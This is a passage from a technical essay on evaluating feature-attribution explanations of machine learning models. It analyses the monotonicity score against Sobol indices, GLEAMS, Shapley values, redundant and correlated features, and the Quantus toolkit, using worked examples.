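where X₋ᵢ stands for all features except i. The expectation on the right is the unnormalised total Sobol index of feature i. Dividing it by the variance of the output gives the usual total index, which is the share of the variance that remains on average when only feature i is unknown.

For the small model with features uniform between 0 and 6, the averages differ considerably from the losses at the explained point:

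| Expected loss | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At (3, 1, 2, 5) | 3 | 2,125.8 | 64 | 7 |
| Average over all points | 1,555.2 | 2,764.8 | 96 | 6 |
| Total Sobol index, unnormalised | 777.6 | 1,382.4 | 48 | 3 |

Feature x₁ has the lowest expected loss at the explained point but the second highest on average. An attribution method that always ranked x₁ second would therefore rank it correctly for the model overall but incorrectly at this point. The identity holds only for average losses, so the average of many monotonicity scores can differ from the score computed from the averaged losses.

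The total index counts each interaction in full for every feature involved, whereas the Shapley value divides the interaction among those features. A method that divides interactions can therefore rank features in a different order from their average losses, even if it is computed exactly.

Partial dependence seems better suited to global monotonicity. Visani describes turning its curves into attributions by taking the standard deviation of each feature's curve. If a model adds up separate functions of its features, each curve is the feature's own function plus a constant. The variance of the curve then equals the variance part of the global expected loss, provided that both use the same distribution, so the two quantities differ only by the squared offset.

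### The GLEAMS experiment

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau compared GLEAMS with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence on three datasets. One predicts the quality of wine from 12 features, another the price of houses around Seattle from 19, and the third a symptom score for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease from 26. The test sets contain 735, 3,242 and 882 points. For each dataset the researchers trained an XGBoost model and a neural network with two hidden layers of 264 units. *GLEAMS* gives these average scores on the test sets, with the local score before the slash and the global score after it:

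| Dataset and model | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, XGBoost | 0.38 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.70 | 0.51 / 0.36 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.51 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.85 |
| House, XGBoost | 0.05 / 0.23 | 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.47 |
| House, neural network | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.82 | −0.19 / 0.24 |
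| Parkinson, XGBoost | 0.10 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| Parkinson, neural network | 0.26 / 0.46 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.01 / 0.36 |

The sampling region has its clearest effect with the XGBoost model for Parkinson's disease. GLEAMS has the highest local score, 0.50, but the lowest global score, 0.30. Partial dependence ranks third locally and first globally.

Some of these gaps are tiny. GLEAMS leads SHAP by 0.03 locally and trails LIME by 0.01 globally. The change relative to partial dependence is better supported. The paper gives a 5th-to-95th percentile interval for each average. These intervals seem to describe the spread across test points, since they are far too wide to express uncertainty about averages of hundreds of scores. The local intervals, 0.36 to 0.60 for GLEAMS and 0.16 to 0.34 for partial dependence, do not overlap. For this model, then, which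 of the two methods is more faithful depends on the region.

Partial dependence leads in seven of the 12 comparisons, SHAP in three and GLEAMS in two. The researchers explain that partial dependence is designed to measure a feature's effect on the predictions. Its high local scores are still surprising, because it ranks features by a standard deviation over the whole curve, which gives every point the same ranking. On the neural networks, its local scores average 0.84 for wine and 0.83 for houses. The order of the expected losses apparently changes little from one point to the next in these two cases, so a high local score there doesn't show that an explanation has captured anything specific to the point.

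For partial dependence on the XGBoost house model, the paper gives a local average of 0.51 with an interval from 0.73 to 0.90. At least one of these figures must be a misprint, because if 95% of the scores were 0.73 or above, the average would exceed 0.51 even if the rest were all −1. The interval is probably wrong, since it is almost the same as the neural network's, 0.74 to 0.90. If the average is wrong instead, partial dependence would lead that comparison too.

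### Why did GLEAMS score poorly?

GLEAMS did worst on the neural networks for houses and Parkinson's disease, with local scores of −0.19 and 0.01. The researchers attribute this to the number of features, which makes the model's surface more complex, especially for neural networks. They expect more sample points to help by allowing smaller boxes and more accurate linear models.

The number of points was low for 26 features. The paper gives it as N = 15, but *Parallel approaches for a decision tree-based explainability algorithm* (Loreti and Visani, 2024) reprints the same average scores and gives the number as 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Even 32,768 is small compared with the roughly 67 million boxes that cutting each feature once would produce.

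This shortage also made the local regions not very local. With 26 features, GLEAMS cuts a box only if it contains at least 40 points. If every cut halves the points, each box has only 32 left after ten cuts. At least 16 of the 26 features then still have their whole range, so local and global draws for them are identical. Uneven cuts can make some boxes smaller, but with so few points GLEAMS cannot make a box narrow along most of its features.

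However, the number of features cannot be the whole explanation. On XGBoost, GLEAMS had a local score of 0.50 with 26 features and 0.51 with 12. On the neural networks, its local score was lower for houses, with 19 features, than for Parkinson's disease. A poor linear fit also does not obviously explain a negative score, and the interval for the house network, −0.30 to −0.05, is entirely below zero.

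Unequal box widths could produce negative scores. GLEAMS tends to split along the features whose effects are least linear. If these features also have large coefficients, the boxes become narrow along them, so their local losses are small while their attributions stay large. The published results are not enough to confirm this. SHAP and partial dependence scored above 0.8 with the same boxes, so the boxes alone don't rule out a high score.

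### Recall of known features

The researchers also ran a test with a partly known answer. They trained models on only some of the features and checked how many of those features appeared in an equally long list of top-ranked features. For example, if a wine model uses six of the 12 features and four of them are in an explanation's top six, the explanation's recall is 4/6, or 0.67. A random ranking would have an expected recall of 6/12, or 0.50.

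| Dataset and model | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence | GLEAMS | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, XGBoost | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| House, XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| House, neural network | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Parkinson, XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Parkinson, neural network | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

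SHAP has the best recall in five of the six cases. The researchers call GLEAMS comparable with LIME, but the gap in recall reaches 0.36 on the XGBoost model for Parkinson's disease. Partial dependence, which often has the best monotonicity score, finds only 40% to 50% of the features that the models use. This is no better than chance for wine and houses, and barely better for Parkinson's disease.

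The low recall of partial dependence seems more likely to come from an error in the evaluation, such as a mismatch between features and their scores, than from a weakness of partial dependence. If a model ignores a feature, the feature's partial dependence curve is flat and its standard deviation is exactly zero, so any feature with a curve that isn't flat should rank above it. Recall should therefore be close to 1 unless many of the used features also have flat curves. Recall is also the same for both types of model on every dataset. Given the possible error, these results don't establish that monotonicity rewards explanations that cannot tell used features from unused ones.

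The recall results and the monotonicity scores also cannot describe the same models. A feature the model ignores has an expected loss of zero. If a model uses six of 12 features, a ranking with a recall of 0.5 places three ignored features in its top six. Its monotonicity score can then be at most about 0.64, but partial dependence averages a global score of 0.89 on the neural network for wine. The monotonicity scores presumably come from models trained on all the features, so the low recall is weak evidence against those scores.

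### Whose region should the test use?

The local test used GLEAMS's boxes to judge all four methods. This could favour GLEAMS, because it fitted its coefficients in those boxes, while the other methods describe different regions. Even so, GLEAMS scored higher locally than globally in only two of the six comparisons.

LIME is meant to be a local method, yet it scored lower locally than globally in four of the six comparisons and the same in one. This may be because its explanations cover a wide area. Visani notes that LIME generates its points over the whole input space and then gives more weight to those nearby. LIME's default settings used the same neighbourhood size for two very different loan applicants, and the resulting linear models fitted the credit model poorly around both.

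Testing each method on its own region would avoid favouring GLEAMS, but the expected losses would then differ between methods. A higher score could mean that a method had an easier region rather than better attributions. The original score avoids this by comparing every method's attributions with the same set of losses.

A neutral region would have to be chosen independently of the methods under test. One option is to draw each feature from a fixed fraction of its range, centred on the explained point. This is easy to reproduce, but the formula for small regions shows that it favours gradient times range as the fraction shrinks. Visani argues that the neighbourhood of a linear explanation should depend on the model's curvature and cover the area where the model is almost linear. That suits LIME and GLEAMS, but it biases the test towards linear explanations.

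Reporting the score for several widths, from a small interval to the whole range, would be more informative. If one method scores best at every width, the choice of region matters little for that comparison. If the ranking changes, as it does for Parkinson's disease, the widths at which it changes show which claims each method can support.

Regions can also be used to produce attributions. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) argues that a local method should give no importance to a feature that neither influences the output nor depends statistically on features that do. It shows that LIME and local Shapley values can both violate this principle, even when they are computed exactly and the features are independent. Its alternative, R-LOCO, divides the input space into regions where features have similar importance and applies a global attribution method within each. R-LOCO chooses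 its regions by feature importance, whereas GLEAMS chooses its boxes by how well a linear model fits. R-LOCO's regions could also serve as sampling regions for the monotonicity score, but the score would then favour R-LOCO, just as using GLEAMS's boxes may favour GLEAMS.

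## The view that attributions may answer a different question

Choosing a suitable sampling region helps only if the attributions are meant to rank features by expected loss. Many methods are instead meant to divide the difference between the prediction and a reference output among the features. A feature can account for little of that difference even though the prediction would be very uncertain without it. Attributions that divide the difference correctly may therefore get a low monotonicity score, because the score doesn't measure that division.

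The Shapley value was originally designed to split a shared cost among the people who caused it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* replaces the cost with the model's output and the people with the features. The paper's efficiency axiom requires the attributions to add up to f(x*) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that most additive methods aim to decompose this difference.

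*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) sets a related requirement, called Sensitivity(a). If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The gradient can violate this because it is zero where the function has saturated and become flat.

### Exact Shapley values with a score of −1

The linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, with independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1, has an average output of 3 and an output of 3.7 at the explained point (0.5, 0.6, 1.0). With the average as the reference, the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.7 among the features. In a linear model, each Shapley value is the feature's slope times the feature's difference from its mean, φᵢ = bᵢ(x*ᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

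| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Monotonicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.75 | 0.373 | 0.333 | |
| Shapley value, average as reference | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Saliency | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are exact, so the score of −1 can't come from an approximation error. Feature x₁ has an average value, so it doesn't raise this prediction above the average. It also has the steepest slope, so someone who didn't know its value would misjudge the output the most. In the bank example, an average income cannot explain why an applicant's predicted risk is unusually high, but a guess at the risk made without knowing the income could still be far off.

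The split of expected loss into variance and squared offset shows how the two quantities are related. In a linear model the squared offset is the square of the Shapley value, so

eᵢ = bᵢ² Var(Xᵢ) + φᵢ².

The three losses are 0.75 + 0, 0.333 + 0.04 and 0.083 + 0.25. If the first term, the variance term, were the same for every feature, the Shapley values would always score 1, ignoring ties. They score badly when the features with the largest variance terms have values close to their means.

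The explained point in this example is unusually bad for Shapley values. If explained points are also drawn uniformly, a complete reversal happens at only one point in 36, and the score is negative at about 11% of points. The average score is about 0.63 for Shapley values and about 0.94 for saliency. The objection can explain an occasional negative score in this model, but a negative average over many points would need another explanation.

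The attributions and their score also depend on the reference. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values at the same point are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, and their score is 1. Both sets of values are correct for their own reference.

### Slopes and contributions

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the distinction with two investments. A linear model predicts the capital after ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that the second investment is the better place for another dollar. The contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, show that most of the final capital comes from the first. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.)

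Ancona's group calls slopes local attributions and contributions global ones, but "local" and "global" mean something different in local and global monotonicity. The group concludes that the two kinds of attribution serve different tasks, which converge only when the model is linear. Their own example suggests that even linearity is not enough, because its model is linear and the two kinds of attribution still rank the features in opposite orders.

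Yeh and colleagues adopt the same distinction and recommend comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez mixed the two kinds in their experiments, comparing saliency, which gives slopes, with input times gradient and integrated gradients, which give contributions.

This view offers another reading of the result on their test function, where they called the integrated gradients incorrect for ranking x₀ below x₂ and x₃. The attributions add up to 0.737, the difference between the function's outputs at the explained point and at zero. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the exponential term's contribution between x₀ and x₁ in proportion to their values, 0.24 and 0.48, so x₀ gets half as much as x₁. The attributions divide the difference correctly, even though they rank the uncertainty poorly.

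Whether the monotonicity score favours slopes or contributions can depend on the range of the features. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of explanations in geoscience, uses the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, while their terms contribute 0 and 1 to the output. The study describes the two perspectives as equally valuable. If each feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the expected losses for x₁ and x₂ are 0.273 and 0.044, so the slopes score 1 and the contributions −1. If the range is −π to π, the losses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the scores swap.

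### Redundant features

Redundancy causes a different problem, which a wider sampling region does not fix. An example is the earlier model that outputs the larger of two inputs, with a third feature added so that its monotonicity score is defined: f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃, where every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output to be explained is 1.1, at (1, 1, 1). As before, redrawing x₁ or x₂ alone does not change the output.

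| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Monotonicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Drop after setting the feature to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last row is itself an attribution method, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1. It gets a perfect score even though it assigns zero to x₁ and x₂, which together produce 1 of the 1.1 units of output. The score would be the same if the coefficient of x₃ were 0.0001 instead of 0.1. Redrawing x₁ and x₂ together gives an expected loss of 0.25, fifty times the loss for x₃.

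Expected loss misses this because it measures what a feature adds when all the others are known. The Shapley value also counts cases in which other features are hidden.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that some predictions have more than one ground-truth explanation, although influential papers seem to assume that there is only one. It contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, which are sets of features that are enough for the prediction but would not be if any feature were removed. In this model, either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough to keep the maximum at 1, so an explanation could defensibly credit both features or just one.

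Which explanation is useful depends on what someone will do with it. Subhash and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who receives a list of features to change. Changing a listed feature should change the output. By that standard, the Shapley values above are misleading because changing only x₁ has no effect, so their low score is a useful warning. Subhash and colleagues also describe a scientist who would rather see some irrelevant features than miss a relevant one. For the scientist, the explanation with the perfect score would be worse.

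### Tests that change groups of features

One response to redundancy is to change several features at once. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a faithfulness correlation for groups:

μ = corr_S( Σᵢ∈S aᵢ, f(x*) − f(x* with the features in S at their baseline) )

The user fixes the size of the group S, and the test computes the Pearson correlation over groups of that size. An explanation scores well if groups with larger total attributions cause larger drops in the output. Unlike the monotonicity score, this test keeps the signs of the attributions.

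For the model with redundant features and a baseline of zeros, the result depends entirely on the group size:

| Group size | Shapley values | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

Setting x₁ and x₂ to zero together lowers the output by 1, while setting either of the other pairs to zero lowers it by 0.1. The Shapley values rank the pairs correctly, with sums of 1 for the first pair and 0.6 for each of the others, but the Occlusion-1 attributions, with sums of 0 and 0.1, rank them incorrectly. The same reversal occurs if the test redraws the features at random instead of setting them to zero, since the expected loss is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.005 for each of the others.

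Ancona and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, but Occlusion-1 did not. When pixels were removed one by one in each method's order, Occlusion-1's order changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, integrated gradients' order had the larger effect. The researchers suggest that the middle pixels may be redundant.

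To test this more generally, they measured how closely attributions satisfy sensitivity-n. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of features at each group size, from one feature to about 80% of them. They correlated the summed attributions with the changes in output and averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs from each dataset. In every experiment, the correlation for Occlusion-1 fell as the groups grew. They recommend integrated gradients and some related methods for capturing interactions between features.

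Infidelity, for which lower is better, can also test groups of features, because the user chooses the distribution of perturbations. If the perturbation sets one random feature of the redundant model to zero, infidelity is 0.167 for the Shapley values and 0 for Occlusion-1. If it sets a random pair to zero, infidelity is 0.167 for the Shapley values and 0.333 for Occlusion-1. If all seven nonempty groups are equally likely, the Shapley values have half the error of Occlusion-1, 0.143 compared with 0.286.

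These tests detect redundancy, but one drawback is that the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of features. With 30 features there are about 155 million groups of 15, so the tests have to rely on samples. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be inaccurate because they don't evaluate every group. Yeh and colleagues consider it infeasible to cover all subsets of pixels in a large image, which is one reason they remove squares instead.

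The replacement values are another source of disagreement. Bhatt and colleagues mention several options, including the mean of the training data and values from a generative model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that in deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore features in order of importance, the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice.

More basically, one number per feature usually cannot describe the effect of every group of features. Ancona and colleagues prove that Occlusion-1 and the gradient-based methods they study satisfy sensitivity-n for all n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. For the redundant model, the only attributions that are exact for all pairs are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4, which give x₃ a negative value even though it always raises the output. A poor result on a group test may therefore also come from the limits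 of additive explanations rather than from an error in the method.

### What an attribution claims

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general explanation for such conflicts, arguing that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of attributions does not come with a definite claim. The numbers could be read as predicting how the output changes with each feature, ranking the features by importance, or identifying a set of top features, so someone has to choose a claim before testing it.

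They write a test of an explanation e as

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν,

where ν determines which changed inputs to compare with the original. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response to each comparison, and A combines the assessments into one number. For infidelity, the comparisons are random perturbations, the assessment is the squared error with a minus sign, and the combination is the mean.

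Shanklin's group also considers whether tests conflict because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Different errors seem unlikely to be the main reason, because the scheme reproduces each test exactly and the tests still define different quantities. The group's case against rival ideas is weaker. They argue that all the tests share one standard of accuracy, the model's outputs at the original and changed inputs, but the scheme only covers tests that use this standard. It leaves out ROAR, for example, because ROAR retrains the model.

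Their table of eight tests does not include the monotonicity score, but it can be put in the same form:

| Part of the scheme | Monotonicity score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons (ν) | Choose a feature at random and redraw its value from the sampling distribution |
| Assessment (ℓ) | Record the feature, the loss and the magnitude of the feature's attribution |
| Combination (A) | Average the losses for each feature, then compute Spearman's correlation with the magnitudes |

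This would group it with infidelity and the faithfulness correlation as a test of whether attributions predict or track changes in the output.

The monotonicity score fits the scheme awkwardly. In the faithfulness correlation, each comparison produces a pair of numbers that goes straight into the correlation. The monotonicity score first averages many draws for each feature, so the assessment must also record which feature changed. Otherwise, the draws for two features with equal attributions would be mixed together. The scheme's formal conditions seem to allow this label, but the label doesn't measure how well the explanation did.

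The other difficulty is computing the loss, because the scheme uses only one number from the model's output, such as the probability of the predicted class. This is enough for squared loss on that probability, but cross-entropy over three or more classes needs the other probabilities as well.

On this account, the score of −1 in the linear example means that the Shapley values rank the features incorrectly by expected loss, though they can still divide the 0.7 correctly.

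Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that every test is equally good for every purpose. They examine the notices in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by their Shapley values. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, in that order, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

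The monotonicity score detects this problem. If each factor takes the applicant's value or the reference value with equal probability, the expected losses are 8, 8, 4.5 and 3.125, and the Shapley values score −0.78. That low score is informative for an applicant who wants to know which single correction would help most. But Shanklin and colleagues point to the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one factor then changes nothing, so single changes attribute none of the penalty to either factor. The same problem arises with max(x₁, x₂), and it is why they don't propose single changes as a general rule.

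### The case for testing the ranking anyway

Defenders of the score can reply that the intended meaning of an attribution matters less than how people read it. According to Sarpong and Commey, users ask which features mattered and by how much. Even *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, which defines attribution as dividing up a prediction, says that an attribution can be interpreted as the feature's importance. In its loan example, the attributions show how influential each feature was. If people use attributions to rank features by importance, it is reasonable to test that ranking. Subhash and colleagues warn that explanations that misrepresent a model's decision process can lead users to wrong inferences and harmful decisions.

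Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, similarly require the magnitude of a feature's attribution to reflect its impact on the output, which they call quantitative faithfulness. They take this to mean that attributions should be proportional to the change in output when the feature changes. For differentiable models with continuous features, they prove that a method that meets this requirement either is equivalent to the gradient or relies on a worse approximation of the model. They also report that LIME and SHAP can fail to faithfully explain logistic regression, a simple model whose behaviour is known.

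This supports testing magnitudes, but it doesn't establish that they should be tested against expected loss. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that impact can be quantified in different ways, and their choice favours slopes from the start. In the linear example, someone who asks why the prediction is 0.7 above average also wants a ranking of importance, and the correct ranking for that question puts x₃ first and x₁ last. The defence therefore needs evidence that readers interpret a ranking in terms of uncertainty. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez support that interpretation with a definition and a worked example, not a study of readers.

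The defence seems strongest when an explanation is only a list of "most important features" with no reference. The reader cannot tell from such a list that a feature with an attribution of zero could have changed the prediction more than any other. The defence is weaker when the explanation gives a reference, for example by reporting that the prediction is 0.7 above average and that x₃ accounts for 0.5 of the difference.

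A method with a different stated purpose should still be tested. If its developers could choose the purpose after seeing a low score, no result would count against the method. A method that claims to divide a difference in model output among the features should at least produce attributions with the correct sum, but this check is weak because almost any set of random numbers can be rescaled to have that sum. A stronger check is to compare the attributions with exact Shapley values on models small enough for those values to be computed.

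## How a feature is made unknown

Shapley values, even when computed exactly, depend on what replaces a hidden feature, and so does the monotonicity score. In the bank example, there are three ways to treat an applicant's income as unknown. Independent draws take it from the incomes of all applicants, regardless of this applicant's debts and age. Conditional draws take it only from incomes plausible for someone with those debts and that age. A fixed replacement sets it to one number, such as zero or the average. This choice can change the score even if the limits of the sampling region stay the same.

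### An example with correlated features

In this example, the model is f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃, and the three features are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Features x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95, and x₃ is independent of both. The model does not use x₂. At the explained point (0, 0, 0), the output is 0 and the saliency values are 2, 0 and 1.

With independent draws and squared loss, the expected loss is 2² × 1 = 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₃. Conditional draws are made given x₂ = 0. For normal features with variance 1 and correlation r, knowing one reduces the variance of the other to 1 − r², which is 0.0975 here. The expected loss of x₁ therefore falls to 4 × 0.0975 = 0.39, while that of x₃ stays at 1.

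| Unknown value | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score of saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional draws | 0.39 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fixed replacement, 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed replacement, the mean of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The order of x₁ and x₃ flips once the correlation exceeds about 0.87, because 4(1 − r²) is then less than 1. Both orders are defensible, since the model responds more strongly to x₁, but someone who knows x₂ can estimate x₁ closely and learns nothing about x₃.

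### True to the model or true to the data?

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez let the user choose the sampling distribution. It can be independent of the other features, for an interpretation that is "true to the model", or conditional on them, for one that is "true to the data". They cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP for this, but the phrase is the title of a later paper that Lundberg and Lee co-wrote with Chen, Janizek and colleagues. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses it to describe a dispute about Shapley values, over whether to draw the hidden features independently of the revealed ones or conditionally on them.

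Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent draws with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, a researcher should therefore change it and leave the others alone, which breaks its correlation with them. In their example, the model is f(x) = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are bits that are always equal. If both are 1, the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is ¼, although the model ignores x₂. With independent draws, it is 0.

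This objection does not apply to the monotonicity score, because redrawing only x₂ cannot change the output of a model that ignores it. With conditional draws, however, the expected loss of x₁ is also zero because x₂ reveals x₁ exactly, even though x₁ alone determines the output.

The same contrast appears in the model with correlated features, this time at the point (1, 1, 1):

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
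|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, independent draws | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, conditional draws | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Expected loss, independent draws | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected loss, conditional draws | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

Conditional Shapley values share the credit between x₁ and x₂, whereas conditional expected losses reduce x₁'s credit without giving any to x₂. Both sets of Shapley values score 1 against the independent losses and 0.5 against the conditional ones, so using conditional draws for both the attributions and the losses doesn't improve the agreement.

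Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. Their first case is a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their means, in the order of the Shapley values, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The order from independent draws lowered the log-odds far more. This was close to guaranteed, because the log-odds are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its mean changes them by exactly its Shapley value from independent draws.

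Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes at each position in the ranking, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

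A conditional monotonicity score would not reward this. It would lower the expected loss of the gene the model uses and leave the other genes in the group at zero. "True to the data" therefore has a narrower meaning for the score than for Shapley values. It describes how well the rest of an input reveals a missing value, and the score cannot show that an unused feature is informative about the outcome.

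The argument for the score can support either kind of draw. It relies on the idea of not knowing a feature's value, which favours conditional draws, because someone who knows an applicant's debts and age has some idea of the income. But Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez want to study the model rather than the data, which favours independent draws. Their test function doesn't show which to use, because it comes with no data and therefore no correlations. Chen and colleagues note that the two kinds of Shapley values agree when the features are independent. The two kinds of expected loss also agree in that case.

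*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which the answer depends on why features are correlated. In its two-feature example, the causal values equal those from independent draws if a common cause produces the correlation, and the symmetric conditional values if the features influence each other in a cycle. This approach is hard to combine with the monotonicity score. If income affects debts, a new income should also change the debts, but the score keeps them fixed.

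### Unrealistic inputs

The main objection to independent draws is that they can create inputs unlike any in the training data. In the first example, when x₂ is 0, about 95% of real values of x₁ lie between −0.62 and 0.62. Independent draws fall outside this range 53% of the time. This is harmless for a linear model, which follows the same formula everywhere, but the training data do little to determine a more flexible model's output for such inputs.

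For example, suppose the model has a flaw that adds 10 to its output whenever x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1.5. In real data this happens about twice in a million cases. At the point (0, 0, 0), independent draws of either feature trigger the flaw 13% of the time. The expected loss of x₂ rises from 0 to 13.4, compared with 1 for x₃, and saliency's score falls from 1 to 0.5. With conditional draws, the flaw adds only about 0.0002 to the expected loss of either feature.

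The size of the effect depends on the model and on how much of the input changes. Hooker and colleagues found a very large effect on photographs, but they replaced 90% of the pixels at once. For tables of correlated features, Sarpong and Commey report an argument by Aas, Jullum and Løland that independent draws produce implausibly large Shapley values. In text, even one random word can break a sentence. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez replaced many words at once in their perturbation test, and one of the inputs they print contains the passage "fixers general-purpose deny breaching eroded 's security laws".

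One reply comes from Janzing and colleagues, who separate the true features of a person or object from the numbers that enter the algorithm and consider only the effect of those numbers. On this account, the output for an unrealistic input is still part of the model's behaviour. This is convincing for someone looking for flaws, because x₂ does affect the flawed model's output. It is less convincing for someone who wants to understand an ordinary prediction, which the flaw almost never affects.

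Another response is to keep independent draws but exclude unrealistic combinations, as in a version of Shapley values that Sarpong and Commey describe. Chen and colleagues suggest expressing the model in terms of independent underlying factors, so that changing one factor doesn't create an unrealistic input. The explanation would then be about those factors, which may mean less to a reader than income or age.

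Conditional draws avoid unrealistic inputs only if the researcher knows the conditional distribution. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the need to estimate conditional expectations as a disadvantage of the conditional approach. Janzing and colleagues test a method that gives more weight to data points that resemble the explained point in the known features. For the monotonicity score, this method would need points that resemble the explained point in all features but one, and with many features there may be none. A poor estimate could then change the ranking as much as unrealistic inputs do.

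### A single fixed replacement

With a fixed replacement rᵢ, feature i has only one possible value, and the expected loss becomes a single loss:

eᵢ = l(y*, fᵢ(rᵢ)).

Drawing the same value a hundred times gives the same result as drawing it once, so no expectation is left to estimate. For a feature that enters the model linearly with slope b, the squared loss is b²(rᵢ − x*ᵢ)², without the variance term from the original formula.

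This can reverse a comparison between methods. In the previous section, the exact Shapley values scored −1 and saliency scored 1 for the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at the point (0.5, 0.6, 1.0). Replacing each feature in turn with its mean of 0.5 gives losses of 0, 0.04 and 0.25, so the Shapley values score 1 and saliency scores −1. The fixed replacement measures how far each feature moves the output from its value at the reference, and the Shapley values measure the same thing in this linear model.

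The result also depends on the replacement value. Replacing a black pixel with black gives zero loss, no matter how important the pixel's color is to the prediction. In a model that outputs x², replacing 1 with −1 also gives zero loss, although nearly every other replacement would change the output.

Related tests often use a fixed replacement for a feature. A survey page by the German research centre DFKI lists several tests that set features to zero, and the DocXEval benchmark also uses one fixed replacement.

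### What Quantus computes

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python toolkit with more than 30 tests of explanations. It includes the score as MonotonicityCorrelation and the true-or-false test from AIX360 as Monotonicity. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* applies both to integrated gradients for ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs. Monotonicity returns True for all 20 printed results, while MonotonicityCorrelation ranges from −0.66 to 0.92 and averages 0.23.

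The tutorial's settings for MonotonicityCorrelation differ from the definition in several ways:

| Choice | Definition | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown value | Drawn from a chosen distribution | "uniform" |
| Number of draws | Enough to estimate the expectation | 10 |
| Features changed together | 1 | 3,136 pixels |
| Items in the ranking | 50,176 pixels | 16 groups |
| Correlation | Spearman | Spearman |
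| Attributions | Magnitudes | Left at the default |

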